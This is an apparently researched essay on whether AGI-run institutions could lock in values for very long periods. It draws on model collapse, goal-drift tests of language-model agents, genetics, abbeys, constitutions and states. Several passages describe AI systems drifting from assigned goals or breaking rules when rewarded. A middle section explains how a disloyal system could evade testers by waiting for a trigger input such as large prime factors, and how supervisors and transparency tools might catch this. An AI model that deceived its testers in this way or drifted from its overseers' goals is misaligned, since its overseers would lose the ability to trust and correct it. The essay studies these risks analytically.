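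Most workers would not need to fully understand the founders' goal. They could aim to do whatever the judges would recommend, and ask when they weren't sure. A supervisor would then check whether a worker predicts the judges' verdicts accurately and acts on those predictions, which is easier than checking whether it understands a complicated set of values. Central interpretation also makes departments less likely to develop slightly different values and come into conflict. But a fault in the centre affects everyone, so one suggestion is to have several interpreters who settle their differences before anyone acts.

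Research is harder to manage this way because researchers have to learn. The institution could look for the smallest change that gives a trusted system the skill it needs, then test the changed system. The new researcher would think about a problem at length, and copies that spend much less time on it would have to approve every insight or design.

### Copying from the master

A reset returns every judge to the same original, so mistakes in one copy don't pass to the next. For example, scribes copying a legal code of 1,000 rules might garble one rule in every thousand. If each scribe works from the previous scribe's version, only about 37% of the rules survive 1,000 copyings, and almost none survive 10,000. If every scribe works from the original, each version has about one garbled rule, no matter how many versions came before it.

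Computers can copy files exactly, so even a long chain of copies could be harmless. The danger comes when each system learns from the one before it, as when an AI system trains its successor. Researchers have studied one version of this, model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on their own output gradually lose information about the original data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats the process as a random walk of the model's parameters, which move away from their original values faster if the estimates of them are biased.

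Keeping the original data does much to prevent model collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models tended towards collapse when each generation's output replaced the original data, but avoided it, across a range of sizes and designs, when each new output was added to the original data. The paper also proves, for a simplified model, that the error stays below a fixed limit when data accumulates in this way, no matter how many generations follow.

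A small example shows why. A model learns an average from 10,000 measurements, so its estimate is typically wrong by 1% of the data's standard deviation, which is a measure of their spread. If the next model learns only from 10,000 values that the first one generates, it adds a new error of the same size. These errors partly cancel, but after 10,000 generations the estimate is typically wrong by a full standard deviation. If each model learns from all the data so far, the newest batch is a smaller and smaller part of the total. The nth batch adds only 1/n² as much to the squared error as the first, and

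1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

The typical error therefore never exceeds about 1.3%.

Bias removes that limit. If every generation errs by 1% of a standard deviation in the same direction, the shifts under accumulation are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows forever, but very slowly. After a billion generations, the estimate would be wrong by about 21% of a standard deviation, compared with 10 million standard deviations under replacement.

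Researchers still disagree about how well keeping real data in the training mix prevents model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one analysis in which collapse persists even with real data in the mix, and another that concludes that accumulating data only delays it. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), accumulation prevents collapse but produces a worse final model than training on real data alone. These studies measure how well models reproduce data, so they are only indirect evidence about goals. They suggest that an institution should train each new judge on the founders' own records and keep later judges' verdicts out of the training material.

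Another remedy for collapse is to keep adding new real data. A locked-in institution can't do this once its founders are dead, unless it has stored their minds and can ask them new questions.

### A billion years of verdicts

Suppose the institution's judges make one major decision a day by majority vote for a billion years, or about 365 billion decisions, and each judge is wrong 2% of the time. The table shows the expected number of wrong verdicts if the judges err independently, and the number if they also share a blind spot that makes them all wrong on one case in a million.

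| Judges on each panel | Wrong verdicts if errors are independent | Wrong verdicts with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3 billion | 7.3 billion |
| 3 | 430 million | 430 million |
| 11 | 10,000 | 375,000 |
| 25 | about a 1 in 8,000 chance of even one | 365,000 |
| 101 | practically none | 365,000 |

Twenty-five judges are enough if their errors are independent. But if they share the blind spot, which different briefings might not remove, adding judges can't reduce the number of wrong verdicts below about 365,000. For a 99% chance of avoiding all such errors, the blind spot would have to affect no more than one case in about 36 trillion.

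Most wrong verdicts need not end the lock-in, since the next day's panel starts from the same originals and can reverse a bad tax or appointment. The most dangerous verdicts alter the stored minds or the rules for consulting them. If questions about such changes arose once a century, the shared blind spot would cause about ten wrong answers over the billion years. If they arose once in 100,000 years, the chance of even one wrong answer would be about 1%. An institution could therefore protect itself by almost never changing its judges, but it would also be slow to correct any flaw in them.

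### Who checks the checkers

Systems that test others can drift too, because they may encounter the same arguments. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that only a few testers would need to remain unaffected and report the problem. The institution would then reset both the tested system and the testers.

If a corrupting argument persuades each tester independently with a probability of 90%, the chance that it persuades all 25 is about 7%. With 100 testers, it is about 1 in 38,000. But if any one tester can set off the alarm, and each of the 100 wrongly suspects drift in 1% of tests, 63% of tests will end in a false alarm. The institution could require several testers to agree before the alarm goes off, but then a corrupting argument could escape detection by persuading fewer of them.

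Somebody also has to decide which cases go to the judges. The workers closest to a new problem have usually learned the most, so they are the most likely to have drifted and might treat a crucial case as routine. Random inspections would catch some of these cases. Judges can also reason correctly and still reach the wrong verdict if their briefings are false, so the people or systems that write those briefings have great influence over the outcome.

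Tests can miss disloyalty as well. The three writers argue that testers at least as capable as the system could usually spot anything that would let it recognize a test. A disloyal system might still wait for an input that no tester can produce. For example, the two prime factors of a very large number are easy to check but can be practically impossible to find, so a system could behave well until it saw them. The writers suggest supervising any system that meets such an input and using transparency tools to examine its computations. These tools might reveal that the system's goals had changed without exposing the supervisor to the argument that changed them. The writers think it more likely than not that an institution could eventually build highly transparent AGI if it were willing to pay for it, but nobody has done so yet.

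### Drift or learning

Even honest and capable checkers need a standard for deciding which changes to undo. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest checking for clear contradictions between the new judgement and the original values. They would also suspect drift if a less-informed version of the system, given an accurate summary of the new view, would conclude that someone had broken a rule it never wanted broken. Another warning sign is a verdict that depends on something irrelevant, such as the order in which a judge heard the arguments.

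The test by summary can mistake learning for drift. A surgeon from 1800 who heard that his successors stop patients' hearts and cut them open might be certain that they had abandoned the duty to do no harm. He would have to learn about anaesthesia, infection and heart-lung machines to see why they hadn't, and then he would no longer be an uninformed judge. Varying the order of the arguments can instead miss real drift, because it can't detect a false argument that convinces every copy in any order.

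The right standard depends partly on what the founders wanted. Some would welcome a change that came from careful reflection, while others would treat any departure from their current beliefs as a failure. The three writers also accept that thorough reflection might lead institutions with very different starting points to similar conclusions. This could happen if some form of moral realism (the view that there are moral facts) is true. Institutions could then keep their different values only by refusing to do some kinds of philosophy.

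### An old judge in a changed world

A judge that is restarted after a million years of change may need a long education before it can understand the question. The more it learns, the more chances its values have to shift away from the original's. Teaching several copies differently would show whether the verdict depends on the teaching, though every copy would still have to learn the facts essential to the case.

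The institution might instead use a series of judges. The original would check a slightly better-informed judge, that judge would check the next, and so on up to one that understands the modern world. But this brings back the chain of copies, and the original could question later judges directly only as long as it could follow their answers.

An institution that stagnated completely would avoid most of this, because its old judges would never become outdated, but giving up learning would then be part of its upkeep.

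### Resetting minds that may matter morally

Imposing frequent resets and some of the tests on human minds would raise severe ethical problems. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that AI systems might also be moral patients, meaning beings whose welfare matters for its own sake, so an institution like this could be a moral catastrophe. They leave that question open. Resets that would harm a person might not harm a very different kind of mind, and engineers might be able to design AI systems that resets don't harm. They describe the scheme anyway because unscrupulous people might build it even if it is wrong.

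Waking 25 judges a day for a billion years would mean about 9 trillion awakenings, each followed by a reset or deletion. Tests of an emulated human could include thousands of interviews, simulated drugs, and years in artificial surroundings. If these procedures cause even slight harm, the total harm could be enormous. They might also make the judges less reliable, since a stored founder who cares about her own survival has a personal interest in any verdict that affects how the institution treats its judges.

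### Goal drift in language-model agents

Researchers have begun to measure drift in agents built from language models. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each model's goal was either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. It then received news articles and emails that pushed it towards the other goal but contained no order to switch.

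The drift score is the share of its budget that a model invests in line with its goal without pressure, minus the share it invests that way under pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores after 30 simulated quarters ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. A few extra sentences telling the model to pursue only its assigned goal greatly reduced the drift.

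The models had more trouble in another test, where they had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. Drift tended to increase with the length of the detour, and GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never invested against its goal in 240 runs, some with detours of over 90,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process). However, it sometimes failed to sell all its old stocks.

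Arike and colleagues then tested what caused the drift. Replacing the detour with one token repeated to the same length led to much less drift in most cases, so length alone didn't explain it. When they filled the record with examples of the model replying in random text, drift increased with the number of examples. They suspect that models imitate patterns in their own records, but they call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

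Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the investment test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Under pressure alone, the newer models showed at most minor fluctuations over 30 quarters. The researchers then had each model take over partway through from GPT-4o mini, with a record of GPT-4o mini's drift. Several models now drifted too, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In the hardest version, which included a 32-quarter detour, only GPT-5.1 did. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the stocks they had inherited.

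This suggests a risk in the reset-and-judge scheme. A reset restores the model, but someone still has to tell it what has been happening, and if it reads a corrupted record, it may continue the corruption. Judges might do better with a summary of the facts that leaves out earlier decisions, though they then couldn't draw on precedent.

A model's success on one test also did little to predict its success on another. Qwen3-235B followed its original instructions more often than most of the models when a user's message contradicted them, yet it readily inherited drift. In a simulated emergency room, most models recovered much better from a bad record than they had in the investment fund. Their assigned goal there was to treat insured patients first, and the pressure was to treat the sickest first, a change many people would call an improvement.

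Longer tests suggest that failure can be sudden. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has a "meltdown" in some runs and rarely recovers. These breakdowns are not clearly related to how full the model's working memory is. Frequent resets could limit the damage if someone notices the failure in time.

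### Agents that learn from their own results

The investment tests left the models unchanged, but a long-lived institution would need some systems that keep learning. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes how agents that begin by following rules can start breaking them when their memory of past results repeatedly shows that doing so brings higher rewards. In a group, other agents may copy the successful rule-breaker. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) reports that training models on material they generated makes them refuse unsafe requests less often, and that stored experience can override original constraints. The benchmark *SEABench* (2026) tests for failures like these that arise without an attacker. It keeps the model's parameters fixed, so it can test whether changes outside the model are enough to cause them.

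*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) tested agents that could rewrite their own statements of values. The six groups' average scores covered a range three times as wide when the values were fixed as when the agents could revise them. In a preliminary reading, the revised statements had become longer and more specific to the task. That change fits the worry that practical demands gradually displace founding values, but the main result concerns scores on a coding benchmark, and each version had only ten runs.

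One response is to freeze the working models and train a separate agent to bring them back to the overall goal when they drift. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) takes this approach. The separate agent resembles the supervisors in *AGI and Lock-in*, except that it learns, so someone would have to check it too.

### How far short tests can reach

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no wrong investments in 240 runs of ten scored quarters each, or 2,400 quarters in all. If the quarters were independent, this would give 95% confidence that its true failure rate was below about 1 in 800 per quarter. An institution that makes a major decision every day for a billion years needs a fatal error rate around 45 billion times lower, and no feasible number of short runs could confirm that.

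A failed test doesn't show that lock-in is impossible either. The models in these experiments fall short of AGI, weren't designed to keep one goal for very long periods, and got their goals from written instructions rather than training. The choices were also simple, with only two competing goals and usually a clear right answer. The tests can still reveal weaknesses that a designer would have to remove, such as inherited drift, and show whether a proposed safeguard removes them.

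None of the investment tests changed the world so much that "profit" or "emissions" lost its meaning. To test the old judge's problem more directly, researchers could train a model only on texts from before a certain date, brief several copies differently about modern disputes, and compare their verdicts. If the verdicts differed widely, the scheme would already be in trouble after a century or two of change. Agreement would be encouraging, but the copies could all have misunderstood the modern world in the same way.

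## What long-lived genes and institutions show

Tests on language-model agents cover a few simulated years at most. Genes have faced random failure for billions of years, and some monasteries for more than a thousand, so they provide much longer records of what lasts and why.

Some genes have barely changed in more than a billion years. Histone H4 is a protein that packs DNA inside cells, and the cow's version differs from the pea's in only 2 of its 102 amino acids, although the two lineages separated more than a billion years ago. A few short stretches of ribosomal RNA, part of the machinery that makes proteins, are identical in almost all known life, whose common ancestor probably lived about four billion years ago.

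These sequences have lasted because cells keep copying them, and each round of copying can introduce errors. The DNA molecules themselves break down. The oldest DNA anyone has read is about two million years old, and it survived only in fragments.

### Copying, proofreading and repair

DNA consists of two strands of chemical units called bases, and each base on one strand pairs with a matching base on the other. To copy it, a cell separates the strands, and an enzyme called a polymerase builds a new matching strand for each. *Fidelity of DNA replication* puts the polymerase's error rate at about one in 10,000 to 100,000 bases. A wrong base fits badly and slows the enzyme, which gives it time to cut the base out and replace it. This proofreading makes copying 100 to 1,000 times more accurate.

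The cell then searches the finished DNA for pairs that don't match. *Selective Inhibition of DNA Polymerase Proofreading* calculates the number of errors in a dividing human cell, which copies 12.8 billion bases. The polymerase alone would make about 120,000 errors. Proofreading leaves about 1,280, or some 600 for each of the two new cells, and mismatch repair reduces that to about one per cell.

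A mismatch between two DNA strands reveals an error but not which strand contains it, so mismatch repair needs a way to identify the original. In the bacterium *E. coli*, the old strand carries chemical tags that the new one briefly lacks, and the repair enzymes correct the untagged strand. Once the cell has tagged the new strand too, its enzymes can no longer tell an error from the original, and the cell has no master copy from a billion years ago to check against.

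Bacteria and other microorganisms make only about 0.003 to 0.004 errors each time they copy their whole genome, according to *Fidelity in Archaeal Information Processing*. Two heat-loving species make a fifth as many, which suggests that most microbes could copy more accurately but that the drawbacks would outweigh the benefits. One drawback is that a cell uses more energy to correct each error as accuracy rises.

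Even this accuracy can't explain why some sequences have lasted so long. *E. coli* has about 4.6 million bases, so at 0.003 errors per genome, a given base mutates about once every 1.5 billion times it is copied. A microbial lineage that divides 100 times a year copies its genome 100 billion times in a billion years. Each base would mutate about 65 times, leaving nothing recognisable of the original sequence.

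### The error threshold

Natural selection removes serious errors that remain, because a cell with a badly damaged histone gene usually dies or leaves few descendants. But the chemist Manfred Eigen showed in 1971 that selection can maintain only a limited amount of information at a given error rate.

Suppose a sequence has L bases and each has a probability u of changing when a cell copies it. The chance of a perfect copy is (1 − u)ᴸ, or approximately e^(−uL). If the original sequence leaves σ times as many copies as its mutants do, it persists only if enough of those copies are perfect:

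σ e^(−uL) > 1, so L < (ln σ) / u

If the original leaves ten times as many copies as its mutants and the polymerase makes one error in 100,000 bases, selection can maintain at most about 230,000 bases. *E. coli*'s genome is 20 times as long. Proofreading that makes copying 100 times more accurate raises the limit to 23 million bases, which is enough for *E. coli*. Stronger selection helps much less, because the limit depends on the logarithm of σ, the ratio of the original's copies to its mutants' copies. If the original left a hundred times as many copies as its mutants, the limit would only double.

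Above the error threshold, the original sequence disappears even though it still reproduces fastest, and the population becomes a changing mix of mutants. The threshold is very roughly one error per genome copy, so microbes that make 0.003 errors per copy are well below it.

An archive that restores its files from a master copy has no such limit on length, because errors don't pass from one copy to the next. The threshold matters more for systems that build or train their successors and have nothing else to compare them with.

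### Muller's ratchet

Even well below the threshold, a population can lose its best version by bad luck. The geneticist Hermann Muller described how this happens in organisms that reproduce without sex. If every individual without harmful mutations happens to die or have only mutated offspring, the best remaining ones have one mutation each. The population can later lose those by chance too, leaving a minimum of two mutations, and so on. Biologists call this Muller's ratchet because the loss is very hard to reverse.

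How fast the ratchet turns depends largely on how many individuals have no harmful mutations. In a standard model, that number is about

N e^(−U/s)

where N is the size of the population, U is the average number of new harmful mutations per offspring, and s is the fraction by which each one reduces reproduction. In a population of a million where each mutation costs 1%, a U of 0.003 leaves about 740,000 individuals without any. If U is 0.1, only about 45 remain, and a run of bad luck could soon eliminate them.

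Sexual reproduction can reverse the ratchet, because two parents with different faulty genes can have a child who inherits the working version of each. Damaged copies of a file can be repaired in a similar way, by taking the majority version at each position, provided the copies are damaged in different places. An institution that holds several imperfect copies of a founding mind could repair the files this way, but it would be harder to use a majority vote to correct the judgements of minds that have since learned different things.

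### Discarded offspring

Selection removes faulty copies when they die or fail to reproduce, so a population has to produce more offspring than it needs to replace itself. If harmful mutations occur at random, with an average of U new ones per offspring, a fraction e^(−U) of offspring have no new ones. A parent then needs e^U offspring on average to have one with no new harmful mutations. With a U of 0.003, that takes about 0.3% more offspring than if there were no mutations. With a U of 1, it takes 2.7 offspring, and with a U of 5, about 148.

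An institution that relied on selection would likewise have to found more branches than it needed and close those that failed. It would also have to design a test for failure, because a branch whose officials have forgotten the founders' purpose can still collect taxes and train new officials. Cells don't need a designed test, because a cell whose essential proteins don't work can't multiply.

Selection therefore preserves whatever helps a lineage reproduce, whether or not anyone values it. Cows and peas have nearly the same H4 protein, but the DNA that encodes it has changed at many positions where a different base produces the same protein. Fish in dark caves have repeatedly lost their eyes. Most mammals make their own vitamin C, but humans and monkeys inherited a broken copy of a required gene, probably because their ancestors got plenty of the vitamin from food.

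Tomasik notes that humans value quite different things from their fish ancestors. Yet humans inherited those ancestors' histones almost unchanged. Billion-year-old genes therefore show that repair and selection can maintain information for that long, but they don't suggest that values would last unless survival depended on them. Like the cave fish's eyes, the instruction that Shulman's space probes would follow only at the end of their journey could deteriorate without harming a probe along the way.

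### Machines that build machines

Even perfect instructions may not protect a system that has to build its own replacements. In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, Kowald (2016) tries to explain why no self-copying spacecraft from another civilisation seems to have reached the solar system. Such a probe would land on an asteroid, build copies of itself and send them to other stars. He argues that the machinery gets worse with each generation, even if no bit changes in the probe's computers.

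The idea comes from research on cells in the 1960s and 1970s. Ribosomes build proteins and are partly made of protein, so inaccurate ribosomes build even less accurate ones. In mathematical models of this process, if accuracy is below a critical level, errors grow until the cell can't make working proteins, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Above that level, the error rate becomes stable, as it normally does in living cells. Probes face the same danger because a machine that cuts, welds and weighs imprecisely builds a slightly worse one.

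Kowald illustrates the decline with a toy model. After n generations, a probe has a functional quality of

S(n) = qⁿ

and takes T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d) years to copy itself, where S_d is the quality below which it can't copy itself at all. He assumes that each copying loses 5% of function, so q is 0.95, and that copying stops at 10%. With k set to 425, the first copying takes about 500 years. The stars are 5 light years apart, and each journey takes another 500 years. The probes cover their first 100 light years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in another 114,000. They stop after 45 generations, just short of 225 light years from home. Without the decline, they would have travelled that far in 45,000 years.

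The distance depends heavily on the assumed 5% loss per copying. With a 0.01% loss, the same model would allow about 23,000 generations and 115,000 light years, roughly the width of the galaxy. The model also leaves out the possibility that errors settle at a stable level, although Kowald accepts that engineers could in principle build a probe that works this way.

He argues that nobody would want to. High accuracy requires extra inspections and equipment, which slow down each copying, and the sponsors care most about nearby stars and results within their own lifetimes. He puts the longest plausible lifespan at a few thousand years. An institution trying to last a billion years would have different priorities, and if its staff didn't age, it could wait for slower, more accurate copying. The main lesson for lock-in is therefore that a design has to be above the critical accuracy before it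 starts making copies.

A machinist can make three rough metal plates flatter than any of them was at the start by rubbing them against one another in turn. Machines can also measure against a standard that wasn't copied from earlier machines. Until 2019 a metal cylinder near Paris defined the kilogram, and over about a century its official copies drifted from it by around 50 micrograms. Metrologists now define the kilogram by a constant of nature, which can't wear out. A probe could similarly check lengths against the wavelength of light instead of a ruler that its parent made.

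Carl Sagan feared that self-replicating probes would mutate and evolve beyond anyone's control. In reply, *Self-Replicating Probes Are a Reliable Strategy for ETI* (Ellery, 2024) proposes protecting the probes' instructions with error-correcting codes like those the Voyager spacecraft use to send data home. Ellery argues that the energy needed for physical repair limits DNA repair, whereas a computer only has to flip a bit back. Engineers could therefore make copying errors as rare as they liked, with extra protection for critical instructions such as the number of offspring. This answers Sagan's worry about mutation, but not Kowald's about worn or badly made tools.

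Ellery also says that spreading through the galaxy takes only 23 generations in any line of descent. Kowald's probes would still have about 31% of their function after 23 generations and could keep copying themselves. But at 5 light years a journey, they would have travelled only 115 light years. To cross the galaxy in 23 generations, they would have to average thousands of light years a journey, and each journey would take hundreds of thousands of years at Kowald's speed of 1% of the speed of light.

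In *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Centauri Dreams, 2026), a metallurgist asks whether any material could survive even 10,000 years in transit. He also asks whether anyone has worked out every step from asteroid rock to finished iron parts without supplies from Earth, and whether a probe could make electrical insulation and chip packaging from inorganic materials alone. A probe carrying the equipment for all this might be too heavy to launch. Speaking as a practitioner, he suspects that these problems limit replication more than the laws of physics do.

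An institution that stayed on Earth could avoid the long journeys and use existing industry. But Finnveden's petabyte archive, which replaces failed hardware for a billion years, depends on factories that can keep rebuilding themselves without losing accuracy.

### Benedictine abbeys

Monasteries have some of the longest records of any human institution. *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys* (Rost, Inauen and colleagues, 2008) covers every Benedictine abbey for men that ever existed in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland. The 133 abbeys lasted 604 years on average, counting those still open in 2008 up to that year.

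Rost and colleagues then left out the years before 1000, ignored temporary closures, and counted an abbey that closed completely and reopened as two foundations. This gave 150 foundations with an average life of 463 years. About 17% never closed, and 4% closed voluntarily. Outside forces ended 53%, mostly during the 16th-century Reformation and when governments seized church property in the 19th century. The remaining 26% failed for internal reasons. Half of these closed because of mismanagement, such as poor discipline, insolvency or a shortage of recruits. The others failed through a loss of control, including hostile takeovers, or became collegiate churches, whose members could own private property.

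By these figures, an abbey had about a 1 in 550 chance of ending in any given year. Without closures by outsiders, internal failures would have ended about 1 in 1,700 a year. That internal rate is nearly 60 million times what a billion-year lock-in could tolerate.

The outside closures also came in waves that struck many abbeys at once. Each abbey governed itself, which could protect it from another abbey's bad abbot but not from a political movement hostile to all abbeys. Rost and colleagues suggest that the abbeys' own wealth and loss of reputation may have helped turn people against them.

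The last abbey to close from an internal cause did so in 1862, and Rost and colleagues see the record since then as consistent with governance having become good. But only about 25 of the abbeys survive. At the earlier rate, that many abbeys would have had about two closures from internal causes between 1862 and 2008, with a 12% chance of none, so the evidence of improvement is weak.

A written rule probably helped the abbeys last. They all follow the Rule of Saint Benedict, and although they have argued over how to divide the day between prayer, reading and work, Rost and colleagues say the abbeys always returned to its ideals. Outsiders also inspect the abbeys on visits called visitations. *How a multiple orientation of control reduces governance failures* (Inauen, Osterloh and colleagues, 2014) studied these visits through surveys and interviews covering 96 Catholic religious communities,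 and describes them as an important pillar of monastic governance. The visitors can compare an abbey's conduct with a fixed text, somewhat like the judges in *AGI and Lock-in*.

But the visitors belong to the same church and can come to share its changing views. The abbeys preserved their structure better than the way of life it was meant to protect. Their offices, self-government and lifelong membership for monks changed little, but education, ownership and even the order's values were disputed.

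### National constitutions

Constitutions exist to limit later change, yet only half last more than 19 years, according to the Cline Center's summary of *The Endurance of National Constitutions* by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton. An abstract of *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* gives an average lifespan of 17 years across all countries since 1789. The difference may come from how each figure treats constitutions that are still in force.

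I·CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) quotes the book's estimate that a constitution's risk of replacement peaks at about 27 in 1,000 a year at age 15 and falls to about 20 in 1,000 by age 50. This decline is too small to help much over long periods. If the risk stayed at 20 in 1,000, a 50-year-old constitution would have a 14% chance of lasting another century and about a 2 in a billion chance of lasting another 1,000 years.

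Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, treat ambitious executives as a principal threat. The people best placed to overthrow a constitution are often the ones it puts in power. They also find that wars and other crises make constitutions less stable.

Only 14 of 900 national constitutions had reached 100 years, according to a paper by Ginsburg and Melton reported in The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014). That count makes long life look rarer than it is, because many of the 900 are too recent to have reached that age. Ginsburg and Melton attribute the long life of Norway's constitution, which dates from 1814, mainly to how easy it is to change.

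The Norwegian constitution is a poor model for anyone who wants to preserve particular values. The original text barred Jews, Jesuits and monastic orders from the country. Parliament removed the ban on Jews in 1851, on monastic orders in 1897 and on Jesuits in 1956. The constitution lasted partly because Norwegians could remove some of its original provisions.

### States that age

Researchers disagree about whether states become more fragile with time. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes a study by Arbesman of 42 ancient empires, which found that an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. To provide a larger sample, Kemp collected start and end dates for more than 440 states spanning about 5,000 years.

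*States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (Resilience, 2024) describes how Scheffer and colleagues analysed 324 pre-1800 states and 291 societies from a separate database called Seshat. In both datasets, the risk of ending rose over the first two centuries and then stayed roughly constant. Possible reasons for the rise include growing inequality, conflict within the elite and environmental damage, but the lifespans alone can't show which of these mattered.

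Neither pattern favours lock-in. At a constant 1 in 200 risk of collapse each year, which roughly fits an average lifespan of two centuries, a state has about a 0.7% chance of lasting another 1,000 years.

These lifespans also depend on what counts as an end, which the historians who supplied Kemp's dates define differently. In some cases a whole society collapsed, while in others it only replaced one dynasty with another or changed its form of government, as when the Roman Republic became an empire. Kemp also left out 30 cases because it was unclear whether they were states or when they began and ended. These include the Papal States and the Venetian Empire, which both lasted unusually long.

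| Institution | Sample | Typical life | Risk of ending each year | What counts as an end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benedictine abbeys | 150 foundations since 1000 | 463 years on average | about 1 in 550 | complete closure or a change into a collegiate church |
| National constitutions | about 900 | half last more than 19 years | 27 in 1,000 at age 15, 20 in 1,000 at age 50 | replacement, but not amendment |
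| Pre-modern states | 324 | about 200 years | rises for two centuries, then levels off | collapse, a new form of government or a new dynasty |

These measures can miss a change of values when an institution keeps its name, and can record an end when the values survive. Norway kept its constitution but dropped some of its principles, while a new Chinese dynasty might keep the old examinations, law codes and Confucian texts. The researchers who studied ageing states said in a University of Exeter statement that some societies survived crises and lasted much longer, but "had to reinvent themselves in the process". Such reinvention would often count as a failure of lock-in.

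### Four past causes of instability

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that past governments fell for reasons that may no longer apply. They discuss foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology, and internal rebellion, but don't claim that the list is complete or that the causes are separate.

**Foreign intervention** includes conquest, as when the Spanish and their local allies destroyed the Aztec empire when it was about a century old. It can also be less direct. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith partly because they could see that people in other societies were richer and happier. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns, but began rearming after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

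A world government would remove these influences on Earth, and the three writers need only claim that one is feasible. But it would also remove a form of redundancy. When the western Roman Empire fell, the eastern half survived for almost another thousand years. If a world government falls, no other branch is left to continue its work unless it has deliberately kept one separate. Without a world government, rivals will remain, along with the competition between values that Hanson describes.

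**Ageing and death** can disrupt lock-in because successors may want something different. Caplan emphasises succession, while Sandberg estimates that ending ageing would add only four years to the average dictator's rule. Both could be right. Caplan discusses the Soviet Union and communist China, where one party kept power for decades, so leaders' deaths were among the few chances for change. Sandberg's average includes dictators whom rivals would soon have removed anyway.

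The benefit of removing one cause therefore depends on which others remain. Suppose each of the four causes would on its own end a government after 800 years on average, so that together they end it after 200. Ending ageing alone would raise the average to about 270 years, removing two causes would raise it to 400, and removing three would raise it to 800. The government could last for many thousands of years only if all four were removed and nothing else replaced them.

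Abbeys replaced all their members many times over, which suggests that an institution can survive its members' deaths. But the abbeys' disputes suggest that replacing members also creates repeated chances for values to change. AGI staff could avoid dying, but they would still have to learn, and learning could cause their values to drift.

**New technology** can favour some values over others. Farming led people to live in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy and probably weakened egalitarian values. Printing helped spread Protestantism. Such changes should stop at technological maturity. Even before then, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it implausible that a new technology would let a previously powerless group defeat a dominant coalition with unlimited loyal AI systems.

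That argument applies to technologies that change who wins a fight, but less clearly to those that change what the winners want. Many princes who closed monasteries during the Reformation were already in power and had adopted Protestant beliefs. A dominant institution would need rulers or AI systems whose goals stayed fixed when they encountered new ideas, and military dominance alone wouldn't ensure that.

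Internal rebellion can succeed when soldiers or officials turn disloyal. Loyal AGI staff would remove that danger. Rebels can also overcome resistance from a government's supporters, but the three writers think a government with a large enough advantage in power would prevent this. Past rulers couldn't watch everyone, partly because secret police were expensive and could be disloyal.

The outcome then depends on whom the AI systems obey. If they obey a ruler, they could help an ambitious executive overthrow the constitution, and no soldier or official would be in a position to refuse. They could stop the ruler if they obey the constitution instead, but someone would have to interpret the text for them. Most internal failures of abbeys also came from trusted people at the top misusing or mishandling their position.

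Removing these causes therefore depends mainly on establishing a single dominant power and ensuring that its AI systems keep the intended goals. Ending human ageing is almost optional, because an institution whose AI systems kept their goals could outlive all its founders.

### What past failure rates can still tell us

If AGI removed all four causes, how long past states survived would be little evidence of how long a new institution might last. Smallpox was a major cause of death until vaccination ended it, and we can't use mortality figures from before then to predict what will kill people afterwards. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are therefore right that past instability isn't strong evidence that stability is impossible.

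Removing known causes also doesn't show that the remaining risk is tiny. The 324 states that Scheffer and colleagues analysed existed for a combined total of roughly 65,000 years. Even if historians could show that none of them ended for any reason outside the four causes, we could be 95% confident only that other causes end fewer than about 1 in 22,000 states a year, by the same statistical rule that limits tests of shared failures in archives. To have a 99% chance of lasting a million years, an institution needs a total risk below 1 in 100 million a year. The historical record is thousands of times too short to confirm a risk that low. It also can't include failures that only an AI-run state could have, such as a flaw in software that every official shares.

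Doubts about whether AGI can remove all four causes also limit confidence. If each has an independent 90% chance of being removed, the chance of removing all four is about 66%. Any cause that remained at anything like its past rate would almost certainly end the institution within 10,000 years. The chances probably aren't independent, because success against rebellion, succession and some effects of technology would all depend on keeping AI systems loyal. That makes removing all four more likely than 66%, but a single alignment failure could bring several causes back at once.

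Past rates are most useful for the transition, when an institution is still exposed to ordinary politics. If a new world government needed 100 years to remove the four causes and had a 1 in 200 chance of failing each year until then, it would have about a 61% chance of surviving that long. If it needed 500 years, the chance would be about 8%.

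## What upkeep would cost

An institution that removed every past cause of collapse would still have to spend resources on its safety for as long as it wanted to last. It would have to store and correct its records, replace its machines, test and supervise its AI systems, and watch outsiders. It might also have to give up learning or growth that it considered too dangerous.

These costs grow at different rates. The founding record stays the same size however rich the institution becomes, but supervision costs grow with the amount of work AI systems do, and surveillance costs grow with the number of people. Forgone growth, which would not appear in any budget, could cost more than everything else combined.

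### Storing the record

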